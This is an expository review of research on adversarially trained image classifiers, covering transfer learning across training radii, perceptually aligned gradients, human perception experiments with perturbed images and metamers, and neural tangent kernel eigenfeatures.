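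### What the choice of radius leaves uncontrolled

A larger training radius also lowers the source network's accuracy on ImageNet, and earlier work had found that more accurate ImageNet networks transfer better. Salman and colleagues propose that robustness and source accuracy have separate, opposing effects. As evidence, they trained six more network designs at a radius of 3 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Among these networks, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for standard versions of the same designs. More data may not prevent the loss of source accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, adversarial pretraining can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs even with unlimited data.

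The peak of a downstream curve may thus be the radius at which a growing benefit and a growing harm balance, rather than the critical radius of any feature. This harm alone cannot explain why the peaks differ between tasks, because all the tasks use the same source networks. But some tasks may depend more than others on whatever makes a network good at ImageNet. ImageNet has many categories for dog breeds and bird species, which could be why the curves for Pets and Birdsnap fall along with ImageNet accuracy.

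Picking the best of nine robust radii also biases the comparison towards robust networks. Salman and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the radius with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another. This removes the effect of luck in training the new classifier, but the source network is the same for every seed, so the effect of luck in training it remains. Some of the curves are also noisy. On Cars, for example, the widest network scores 49.5% at radius 0.25, 38.8% at 0.5 and 48.7% at 1. For Food or SUN397, where ResNet-50 gains half a point or less, the position of the best radius means very little.

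Training the widest network at a radius of only 0.01 raises its fixed-feature accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.7% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100, with smaller rises on nine of the other ten datasets. The same training changes the accuracy of the other three designs by between −1.6 and +2.5 points on the two CIFAR datasets. If a radius of 0.01 removed an important group of very fragile features, we would expect some sign of this in the other designs too. The widest standard network may instead have learned unusually poor features for transfer.

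The choice of design affects the headline gains, because the widest design supplies the best robust network on all twelve datasets. On Food, its best robust version beats its standard version by 4.2 points, while each of the other designs gains half a point or less. Salman and colleagues attribute this pattern to width, which they say continues to help robust networks after standard ones have stopped improving. The large gains on CIFAR do not depend on the widest design, since they appear in every design and grow over most of the range of training radii.

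### The regularisation objection

Perhaps adversarial training helps because it is a form of *regularisation*, a restriction on what a network can learn that discourages it from fitting peculiarities of its training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argue that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. They prove an upper limit on the gap between a network's loss on the downstream task and its loss on the source task. This limit never rises as the set of permitted feature extractors shrinks, and adversarial training is one way to shrink that set.

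Xu and colleagues then regularised ResNet-18 networks in other ways and tested transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. When they controlled the size of the weights in the final linear classifier, robustness and transfer were negatively correlated, at about −0.9. Heavy weight decay and a strong penalty on the features' sensitivity to pixels also improved transfer but lowered the network's accuracy under attack.

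Xu and colleagues' measure of transfer makes these results look stronger than they are. It takes the change in downstream accuracy relative to a standard network and subtracts the change in source accuracy, so a network can score well by getting worse at the source task. For example, the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained at radius 3 loses 8.4 points on Pets and 13.0 on ImageNet, so it scores +4.6 and counts as transferring better to Pets than the standard network. However, Xu and colleagues also report that simple regularisation sometimes beats both standard and adversarial training in absolute accuracy.

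Their blur experiment is the most relevant to the image-resolution test. They trained ImageNet networks on blurred or shrunken pictures, and relative transfer to CIFAR-10 improved while robustness fell. A network can therefore learn coarse features that suit small pictures without becoming robust. Coarseness and robustness usually occur together in Salman and colleagues' experiments, and the benefit for CIFAR may come from the coarseness.

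How well a network transfers seems to depend on which changes it learns to ignore, and not only on regularisation in general. Utrera and colleagues trained a source network with random noise in place of adversarial perturbations. It transferred better than a standard network to all six of their datasets, but the adversarially trained networks did considerably better. Salman and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks transferred better than networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which is another way of steering a network away from fine detail.

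The best radius for a task also depends on the amount of downstream data, not only on the task's features, as one would expect if part of the benefit is regularisation. With 400 images of house numbers, Utrera and colleagues' radius-3 network reached 62.0% and the standard one 37.3%. With all 73,257 images, the scores were 96.0% and 95.3%. On CIFAR-10, the source trained at 8/255 was ahead of the standard one with 1,600 images but behind it with the full training set, where they scored 94.6% and 95.4%.

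### Transformers and large pretrained models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full grid of radii on vision transformers. Most recent work takes a large pretrained network and adds adversarial training at one or two radii. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best, so it needs no new classifier. The table gives results on unaltered pictures for one fine-tuning method, FARE:

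| CLIP version | ImageNet | ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | Finding a COCO photograph from its caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.5 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 36.5 |
| ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 59.7 | 38.6 |
| ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 56.7 | 34.2 |

The effect on performance again depends on the task. Accuracy on drawings hardly changes at the smaller radius, while accuracy on difficult photographs falls by 30 points. Finding photographs from captions works best at the smaller radius, although three versions are too few to show where performance peaks.

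Accuracy falls sharply on fine-grained tasks. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, a 2025 comparison of defences for CLIP, three methods of adversarial fine-tuning reduced accuracy on Flowers from 65.4% to between 36.7% and 48.0% at the smaller of two radii, and to between 27.8% and 41.0% at the larger. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP respond much less to slight variations in the pixels, which is a likely reason for the drop.

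Some of the damage may come from brief fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Wang and colleagues instead trained a version of CLIP adversarially from the start on a very large collection of web images. It scored 74.8% on ImageNet and 68.3% on drawings, and retrieved the right COCO photograph 49.2% of the time. The comparison is loose because this network is also larger and learned from different data. Still, a robust transformer can evidently perform well on many tasks when it is not under attack.

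The benefit of robust pretraining may shrink as networks grow. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks, including transformers, after adversarial fine-tuning on six downstream datasets. Robust pretraining was clearly best when compute for fine-tuning was scarce, but it brought limited gains in larger networks. The scores combine accuracy on ordinary and perturbed images, so they do not isolate the effect that Salman and colleagues measured.

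A low score at a large radius may also reflect how training went. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) started from standard networks and applied adversarial training on the downstream task. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell as the radius grew, most on Aircraft and least on Caltech, which looks like the division between fine and coarse tasks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, a vision transformer reached only 6.4% on Aircraft. When they began with no perturbations and gradually raised the radius to 4/255, it reached 58.6%, so features made unusable at that radius do not explain most of the missing accuracy.

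## How closely gradients match human perception at each training radius

Accuracy on a new task shows whether a network's features are useful, but not what they respond to. Researchers can examine that more directly by viewing the network's gradients as pictures. An *input gradient* records how fast the network's score for a chosen label changes as each pixel value in an image increases slightly. It has one entry per pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image. For a standard network, this image is mostly noise. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look far more like the object in the photograph, a property later researchers called *perceptually aligned gradients*.

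Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that researchers have used "perceptually aligned gradients" to mean different things. Sometimes it means that the gradient highlights the parts of the image that matter for the label, such as the bird and not the branch. At other times it means that an attacker who follows the gradient much further than usual turns the image into a recognisable member of another class. A network could show one without the other, because the highlighting depends on the gradient at a single unaltered image, while the transformation depends on the gradients at hundreds of altered images along the way.

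### How fragile features dominate a gradient

The linear features described earlier show why a little adversarial training could change these pictures a lot. The wide, medium and narrow directions have standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 and correlations with the label of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because the three features are uncorrelated with each other, the best linear predictor divides each by its standard deviation and weights the result by its correlation with the label. The gradient's components along the three directions are therefore 0.5/2, 0.3/0.5 and 0.2/0.1, or 0.25, 0.6 and 2.

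The narrow feature therefore makes up 90% of the gradient's squared length, although it supplies only about a tenth of the predictor's explanatory power (0.04 out of 0.38). Dropping it would reduce accuracy only slightly but completely change how the gradient looks. Training against an ℓ2 adversary shrinks the feature without removing it. With the reductions of 0.5%, 7% and 62% calculated earlier, its share falls from 90% to 61%.

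A gradient picture therefore mostly shows the most fragile features that a network still uses. The picture can change a lot while the network's accuracy barely changes, even if there is no gap between fragile and robust features.

### Aligned gradients at a radius of 1/255

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found a change of this sort. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, the house-number dataset, at ℓ∞ radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They also tested the SVHN networks, without further training, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. As a comparison, they trained networks on pictures with random noise of increasing strength. All scores are percentages of correct labels:

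| Training radius | CIFAR-10, no attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | SVHN to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 53.98 | – |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 | 75.99 | 74.65 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 | 75.73 | 72.14 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 | 77.26 | 74.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 | 69.25 | 58.20 |

The network trained at 1/255 is as accurate on unaltered images as the standard one, and attacks of size 8/255 almost always fool it. Yet its gradients follow the objects in the images, as do those of the networks trained at larger radii. Aggarwal and colleagues also attacked the networks with perturbations of up to 32/255. The images used to attack the standard network only became noisier, but those used to attack the adversarially trained networks often came to resemble another class, with a cat turning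 into a dog and a frog into a deer.

Accuracy on MNIST rises by 22 points at the smallest radius, barely changes up to 4/255 and then falls. Training on random noise produces almost the same jump, so the gain may come largely from a general tolerance of unfamiliar pictures, though one might also expect a jump and then a plateau if the smallest radius removed one kind of feature and left another intact. The differences between 1, 2 and 4/255 are too small to read much into. In a second test, from MNIST to USPS postal digits, accuracy rose from 75.14% to 82.41% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and fell to 73.99% at 0.3. The network trained with the strongest noise still reached 81.22%, so noise did as well as adversarial training overall and better at high strengths.

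Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring whether a network highlights the right part of a picture. They took networks trained only on species labels and used them to draw a box around the bird in each photograph, counting a box as correct if it matched the true one closely enough. The standard network got 60.4% of boxes right and named the species with 81.1% accuracy. Networks trained at radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 got 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9% of boxes right, but their accuracy at naming the species was lower, at 78.7%, 75.9% and 70.0%. Of these three radii, the smallest gave the best results on both measures.

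Aggarwal and colleagues judged the gradients by eye. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, devised a test that needs no human judge. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size, then made one copy of the dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked ones. They trained a new network on each copy. If gradients highlight the pixels that matter for classification, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

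Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their gradients and tested whether the highest-ranked pixels predicted the label better than the lowest-ranked ones. In adversarially trained networks they consistently did, and a larger training radius strengthened the effect on all four datasets. Standard networks often failed the test, though small ones trained on SVHN passed. Shah and colleagues also built images from a block containing a digit and a block containing an uninformative pattern, with one placed above the other in random order. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. The ranking test measures how well pixels predict the label, which need not match what people notice, but it is good evidence that highlighting improves gradually as the training radius grows.

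### On-manifold and off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues try to explain why robust training has this effect. They start from the idea that natural images occupy a small part of pixel space, a curved surface called the *data manifold*. Near any given image, a few directions lead along this surface to other plausible images, and the rest lead off it. They call a network *off-manifold robust* if changes that leave the surface affect its output less than changes that stay on it.

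Suppose one adds small random noise u, with variance σ² in every direction, to an image x. For small noise, the output f changes by approximately ∇f · u, where ∇f is the input gradient, so the average squared change is

E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≈ σ² · ‖∇f‖²

If one first removes the part of the noise that lies along the surface, only the off-manifold part of the gradient, ∇f_off, still matters, and the average becomes σ² · ‖∇f_off‖². Dividing one by the other gives

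(squared change from off-manifold noise) / (squared change from all noise) = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

The equality is exact as σ goes to zero. The left side measures relative off-manifold robustness, and the right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. If a gradient has length 4 along the manifold and 3 off it, both sides equal 9/25. This is the equivalence theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, which means that a network is off-manifold robust exactly when its gradients lie close to the manifold.

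The theorem does not cover perception, so Srinivas and colleagues add the hypothesis that gradients look meaningful to people when they lie on the *signal manifold*, which contains only variation relevant to the label. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, changing the background may produce another plausible photograph, but the background is not part of the signal. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of every label, have no background component.

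The theorem also doesn't explain why adversarial training, which penalises sensitivity in every direction, should reduce it more in some directions than in others. Srinivas and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that a model needs sensitivity only along the manifold to classify correctly, because that is where the training images differ from one another. Training can remove sensitivity to off-manifold changes without hurting classification, so this should happen first.

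### Three regimes and a peak between them

To test these ideas, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to many levels of robustness, using ℓ2 adversarial training and other methods, such as penalizing the length of the gradient. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. This gave 128 on-manifold directions out of 3,072 at each image, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would be about 96% off-manifold.

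They also needed to measure perceptual alignment. The natural standard would have been the gradient of an ideal classifier, but nobody has one, so they used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates the *score*, the direction in which an image would most quickly become more probable. They compared each gradient with the score using LPIPS, which measures the similarity between two pictures using the activations of an AlexNet network and agrees fairly well with human judgments.

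The results fall into three regimes. Networks with *weak* robustness are accurate, but they are more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, and their gradients do not resemble the score. Stronger training reduces off-manifold sensitivity while on-manifold sensitivity stays about the same. This produces *Bayes-aligned* robustness, where networks are accurate and their gradients are most similar to the score. Even stronger training produces *excessive* robustness, where on-manifold sensitivity, accuracy and alignment with the score all fall.

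Alignment peaked with all three methods: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and the gradient penalty. The CIFAR-10 curves summarise runs with ten random seeds. Alignment also rose and then fell on ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64. For full-size ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues used networks from Salman and colleagues, with ℓ2 radii of up to 5, and reported only the rise.

Similarity to the score increases gradually up to the peak, with no sharp boundaries between the regimes. This fits a spectrum, but the underlying theory divides directions in pixel space into only two kinds, off-manifold and on-manifold. A network whose gradient shifts steadily from off-manifold to on-manifold directions would also produce a gradual rise. The later fall would then come from losing on-manifold sensitivity, and the peak would not require a special kind of feature at intermediate robustness.

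Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, had already seen signs of excessive robustness in the pictures produced by long attacks. They approximated adversarial training as two goals, classifying correctly and keeping the output smooth, and varied the balance between them. When smoothness completely outweighed accuracy, the network was perfectly robust but labelled every picture a ship, and following its gradients produced nothing recognisable. Among their useful networks, all trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the most robust one produced somewhat less recognisable pictures than two others. This is weak evidence that recognisability peaks at an intermediate level of robustness, because the pictures were compared by eye and the networks were trained with different methods.

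### Are weakly robust networks aligned?

Aggarwal and colleagues found aligned gradients in their least robust adversarially trained network, while Srinivas and colleagues found none in weakly robust networks. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different uses of the word "weak". Aggarwal and colleagues use it for networks that fail under a strong attack, and Srinivas and colleagues for networks that remain more sensitive off the manifold than on it. The network trained at 1/255 could easily be weak in the first sense and Bayes-aligned in the second, since it kept all its accuracy and went from 0.01% to 34.33% accuracy under an attack at four times its training radius.

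The radius of 1/255 is also larger than it sounds. On a CIFAR-10 image it allows an ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.22, about seven times the radius of 1/32 at which rebuilt images worked best for standard networks. Networks trained at a tenth of the 1/255 radius might well have noisy gradients, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not train any.

Visual inspection could explain some of the rest. Someone looking at a few gradients sorts them into "noise" and "object", and any gradient past a certain point looks like an object. A gradual rise in similarity can then seem like a sudden jump before 1/255. But inspection cannot explain everything, because Srinivas and colleagues also show gradients from both ends of their range, and these look unaligned to the eye too.

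The norm is a less convincing explanation. Training against an ℓ∞ adversary tends to push small entries of the gradient towards zero, which might leave a cleaner outline at a small radius. However, in the human experiments below, perturbations from ℓ∞-trained networks were considerably less effective than those from ℓ2-trained ones. If the norm had the same effect here, the ℓ∞ networks of Aggarwal and colleagues should have looked less aligned, but they looked more aligned.

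The LPIPS measure has its own problems. Its designers intended it for photographs, and a gradient is not a photograph. The score is also an imperfect stand-in for an ideal classifier's gradient, because it points towards more probable images in general, backgrounds included. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of the log-probability of a label is a difference between two scores:

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

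The subtraction removes whatever is unrelated to the label. Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with a single score, so a network could gain similarity by responding to the background. They also set the diffusion model's assumed noise level by picking the one that gave the best-looking scores, and another level might move the peak. The measure is therefore better evidence that alignment rises and falls than of exactly where it peaks. Applying it to networks with ℓ∞ radii between 0 and 1/255 would show whether the two studies really disagree.

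### From alignment to robustness

If robust training aligns gradients, aligning gradients might also make a network robust. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) tested this by training networks without perturbed images and adding a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty shrinks as the gradient for each class turns towards a chosen target direction. It uses cosine similarity, so it affects the gradient's direction but not its length.

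They tried several targets. The simplest points from the current image to one arbitrary training image of the class. Another points to the average of all images in the class. A third uses a diffusion model and the difference between scores given above. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack at 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
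| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Aligned to a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |

Alignment clearly made the networks more robust, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Under a stronger ℓ2 attack at radius 1, the network aligned to a diffusion model was also more accurate than the adversarially trained one (30.43% versus 18.81%). When Ganz and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, the transformed images looked more like the target classes and the networks became more robust. This relationship is gradual, although they judged the degree of alignment by eye.

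It is less clear that the alignment has to be perceptual. Aligning gradients to an arbitrary photograph of a ship gives most of the benefit, even though the photograph is a crude guide to how a particular frog should change to look like a ship. In the linear example, the difference between two images is typically twenty times longer along the wide direction than along the narrow one, while the standard predictor's gradient is eight times longer along the narrow one. This suggests a simpler explanation, which is that any target made from differences between natural images turns the gradient away from fragile features. The class averages are an especially good target for linear features because the direction from one class average to the other has the largest critical radius.

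*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Aligning gradients with only the edges in an image substantially improved robustness on the full ImageNet dataset, whereas the method of Ganz and colleagues had brought only small benefits on a reduced version. Edges show where an object is but not how to turn it into something else, so highlighting the right parts of an image may be enough for a good deal of robustness.

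### Changing what people see

All the studies above rely on researchers' own impressions or on a formula. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) instead tested 119 people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used ResNet-50 networks with ℓ2 training radii of 0, 1, 3 and 10 to perturb photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine labels.

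The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise a picture after random noise of length 30 is added. But a perturbation of length 30 changes each pixel value by about 20/255, which is much more than in most of this research.

Perturbations of length 30, generated using the network trained at radius 3, stopped people from choosing the original label about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target class within the same size limit.

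The network trained at radius 1 was much less effective than the one trained at radius 3. At radius 10, targeted perturbations worked about as well as at 3, but they had to be slightly larger to get the same result. Gaziv and colleagues calculated the smallest perturbation length that moved more than 10% of answers to the target class, which was 9 for the network trained at radius 3 and 11 for the one trained at 10. The figure for radius 1 was 196, but they define the measure only for lengths from 0 to 30, so only its rank is informative. Effectiveness appears to peak at radius 3, but with only four radii and so small a difference between 3 and 10, the evidence for a decline after 3 is much weaker than the evidence for the rise before it.

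On full-size pictures, an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.7/255 per value, and a radius of 3 allows about 2/255. Aggarwal and colleagues trained their weakest network with changes of up to 1/255 per value, which falls between these, where people's responses change most. Gradients that look aligned to researchers at that radius may therefore still do little to change what other people see.

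In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) reversed the procedure and used a robust network to push pictures further towards their correct class. People who saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds named 75% of the originals correctly and up to 84% of the altered ones. Ordinary image-enhancement software made no significant difference. The altered pictures also helped people to learn new categories. Participants who trained on four species of moth, with alterations that shrank over time, later identified 58% of unaltered photographs, compared with 47% for those who had trained on ordinary pictures. The robust network therefore added information about the class that people could learn from.

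People and robust networks can also make the same mistakes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that perturbed CIFAR-10 images that fool the most robust networks often fool people too. But in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, perturbations typically had to be about twice as large for people as for a second robust network to disrupt both equally often.

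### Differences that networks ignore

Perturbation experiments test whether people respond to the changes a network responds to, but not whether they ignore what the network ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the second question in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used *model metamers*, pictures that differ from a photograph but produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of a network. They made these much like the rebuilt images described earlier, starting from random noise. Participants then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

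Metamers from the late layers of standard networks mostly looked like noise, and people recognised them at close to chance. Adversarial training made them significantly more recognisable in every network tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Even so, people never recognised late-layer metamers as well as natural pictures.

Alignment is partial in that a robust network's gradients mostly point towards changes that people also consider important, but many other changes people consider important leave its activations unchanged. Suppose a network identified dogs only by their ears. Following its gradient would draw ears, which people would recognise, so the network would do fairly well in the perturbation test. But a metamer would only have to reproduce the ears, and the rest of the picture could be anything.

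The match also depends on where an image appears in the visual field. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, rebuilt images from the representation layers of a standard and a robust network and showed them to 12 people in their peripheral vision. Participants could nearly always tell the standard network's images from the originals. With the robust network's images, their performance dropped towards chance as the images appeared further from the centre of gaze, where human vision registers texture more than exact arrangement. The robust network's images still look clearly different from the originals when viewed directly.

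Some of the differences that a network ignores are specific to that network. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers best when other networks did too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched the activations of several networks at once. Other networks recognised 42% of the resulting late-layer metamers on average, while earlier experiments had usually given less than 20%. Scores stayed high for ensembles of both ordinary convolutional networks and robust ones, so combining networks can recover some of the missing alignment without making any single network more robust.

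Feather and colleagues also tested whether more robust networks have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, the correlation was 0.73, but most of this correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two versions of AlexNet made robust by changes to their design were about equally robust, yet one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

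A sample of 25 networks is too small to establish the all-or-nothing effect this result seems to show, in which adversarial training produces recognisability and the amount of robustness makes little difference. The observed correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true one anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. The networks also differed in more than their training radius, which can hide a gradual effect. Gaziv and colleagues kept the design fixed and found that the radius mattered, but they tested only one value between 0 and 3.

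## Robustness and usefulness of the features in a neural tangent kernel

Most of the experiments so far measure a whole network at each training radius. Scoring features one at a time requires a list of features that is not arbitrary. For linear features, Goh took this list from the singular vectors of the data. The theory of very wide networks provides a similar list for features that are nonlinear in the pixels.

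### How a very wide network becomes a kernel machine

A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two images are. A kernel machine compares a new image with every training image and predicts its label from a weighted sum of the similarities.

A network's output f(x; w) depends on the image x and the weights w. As long as training has moved the weights only slightly from their starting values w₀, the output is approximately

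f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

where the gradient is taken over the weights, not the pixels. In a very wide network each weight has to move only a little to fit the training labels, and the approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity. If a training step then adjusts the weights to raise the output on an image x′, the output on x changes in proportion to

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

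The *neural tangent kernel* of two images x and x′ is large when training on x′ also changes the network's output for x. At infinite width, the kernel stays fixed during training and depends only on the network's architecture. For one simple two-layer architecture, it equals (1/2 − θ/2π) times x · x′, where θ is the angle between x and x′ as vectors of pixel values.

Let X be the n training images, Y their labels (+1 or −1) and Θ(X, X) the n×n table of kernel values between them. A network that starts with an output of zero and trains to the end with a squared-error loss will compute

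f(x) = Θ(x, X)ᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

### One feature for each eigenvector

The table Θ(X, X) has n perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length one. Each is a list of n numbers, one per training image, and multiplying it by the table only rescales it by its eigenvalue λᵢ. The prediction therefore splits into a sum of n functions:

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · (Θ(x, X)ᵀ vᵢ) · (vᵢᵀ Y)

The middle factor compares the new image with the training images, weighted by the entries of vᵢ, and the last factor measures how well vᵢ agrees with the labels. Each fᵢ is therefore a feature. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) proposed studying these eigenfeatures one by one in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*

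On training image j, the formula reduces to the j-th entry of vᵢ times vᵢᵀY, so the feature's correlation with the training labels (without subtracting averages) is |vᵢᵀY|/√n. This correlation is never negative, and its squares add up to 1 over all n features. With 10,000 training images, the average squared correlation is 1/10,000, so very few eigenfeatures can be strong predictors on their own.

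If the kernel is linear, x · x′, the eigenfeatures are Goh's singular vectors, and λᵢ is n times the variance of the images along the i-th direction. The ℓ2 critical radius is the correlation times √(λᵢ/n). The wide, medium and narrow features from the earlier example have eigenvalues in the ratio 400 : 25 : 1. So for linear features of equal usefulness, robustness rises continuously with the eigenvalue.

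For other kernels, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) proved a looser bound in *Robust Feature Inference*. If the kernel is smooth in the pixels, a small perturbation changes an eigenfeature by at most an amount of order 1/λᵢ. The change is therefore small for features with large eigenvalues, but the bound does not prove that the others are fragile. In the linear case, the change grows only as 1/√λᵢ. Singh and colleagues also showed that, for a related class of models, a direction with a large eigenvalue is robust only if it aligns with the signal that determines the label.

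The eigenvalue also sets how fast the network learns each feature. After training for time t at learning rate η, the network has learned a share 1 − e^(−ηλᵢt) of feature i. When it has learned 63% of the medium feature, it has learned practically all of the wide one and 4% of the narrow one. Stopping training early therefore filters out fragile features gradually, with no cut-off.

However, some of what a network learns late is fragile without being useful. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied regression, where the network predicts a number. They proved that a very wide network stopped at the right time achieves the best possible rate of worst-case error. If it trains until it fits noisy data exactly, its worst-case error at any fixed radius grows without limit as the dataset grows. This error comes from sharp spikes in the network's output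 at the noisy training points, and these spikes don't help it predict new data.

### Scores for cars and planes

Tsilivis and Kempe measured usefulness and robustness differently from Ilyas and colleagues. They measured a feature's usefulness by its accuracy as a classifier on held-out images, using only its sign. For robustness, they attacked each image with a perturbation aimed at that one feature and measured its accuracy again. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the full radius in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

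Suppose a feature gives the right sign on 1,600 of 2,000 held-out pictures, and 300 of these are still right after the attack. Its usefulness is 1,600/2,000, or 0.8, and its robustness is 300/2,000, or 0.15. A single-step attack finds the worst case for a linear feature but can miss it for a nonlinear one, so some features may be less robust than their scores suggest.

They computed kernels from 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and 5,000 of planes, and used an ℓ∞ attack radius of 8/255. They compared seven designs, five fully connected networks of different depths and two convolutional ones, and plotted the robustness and usefulness of the first 100 eigenfeatures of each. The plots differ little between designs. Features with the largest eigenvalues tend to be robust, while many others are useful but lose almost all their accuracy under attack. Handwritten digits, with all ten classes and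 a radius of 0.3, gave a similar pattern.

Some of the top features are easy to interpret from their input gradients. The fourth seems to represent a picture's dominant colour, and the fifth seems to respond to horizontal edges. The features that are useful but fragile look like random patterns. Since a very wide network learns features with large eigenvalues first, Tsilivis and Kempe concluded that it learns robust features early and fragile ones later. This would explain why networks become more accurate but less robust during training.

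### Two groups or a continuous trail?

*Kernels, Data & Physics (2023)*, a set of notes from Kempe's lectures, describes robust and non-robust groups of eigenfeatures. The plots are not enough to establish whether these groups are separate, because Tsilivis and Kempe did not test whether fewer features lie between them. They also call the coloured boxes that mark regions of the plots arbitrary.

The score can also make features appear to form a group. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so features that an adversary can overturn on nearly every image at 1/255, 3/255 or 7/255 will all score about zero at 8/255. A cluster near zero robustness could therefore come from a continuous range of critical radii or from a distinct class of fragile features. Scoring the same features at several smaller radii would show whether the cluster spreads out.

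Another limitation is that the plots show only 100 features, 1% of the total, taken from the start of the list, where eigenvalues are largest and robust features are most common. Tsilivis and Kempe also found useful fragile features later in the list. The plots are good evidence that robustness varies with the eigenvalue, but they do not show the distribution of robustness over all the features a kernel uses.

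The labels also depend on where a graded score is cut off. A feature counts as useful if it beats guessing, and as robust if its worst-case accuracy is clearly above zero. The feature in the example above has a worst-case accuracy of 0.15, so it would be robust. Ilyas and colleagues would call it non-robust because they use its correlation with the label, which for a feature reduced to its sign is twice the accuracy minus one, or −0.7 here. Every useful feature with a worst-case accuracy between roughly 0 and 0.5 gets different labels under the two definitions.

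### Classifying with only the robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether a standard model can be made robust by keeping only its robust features. They ranked the eigenfeatures by worst-case accuracy and built new kernel machines from the r most robust ones, for increasing r. For cars and planes, this brought some robustness, which peaked at a certain r and then declined. On the ten digits, no value of r gave reasonable accuracy without sacrificing robustness. They concluded that the robust features of standard models are probably not sufficient for robust classification.

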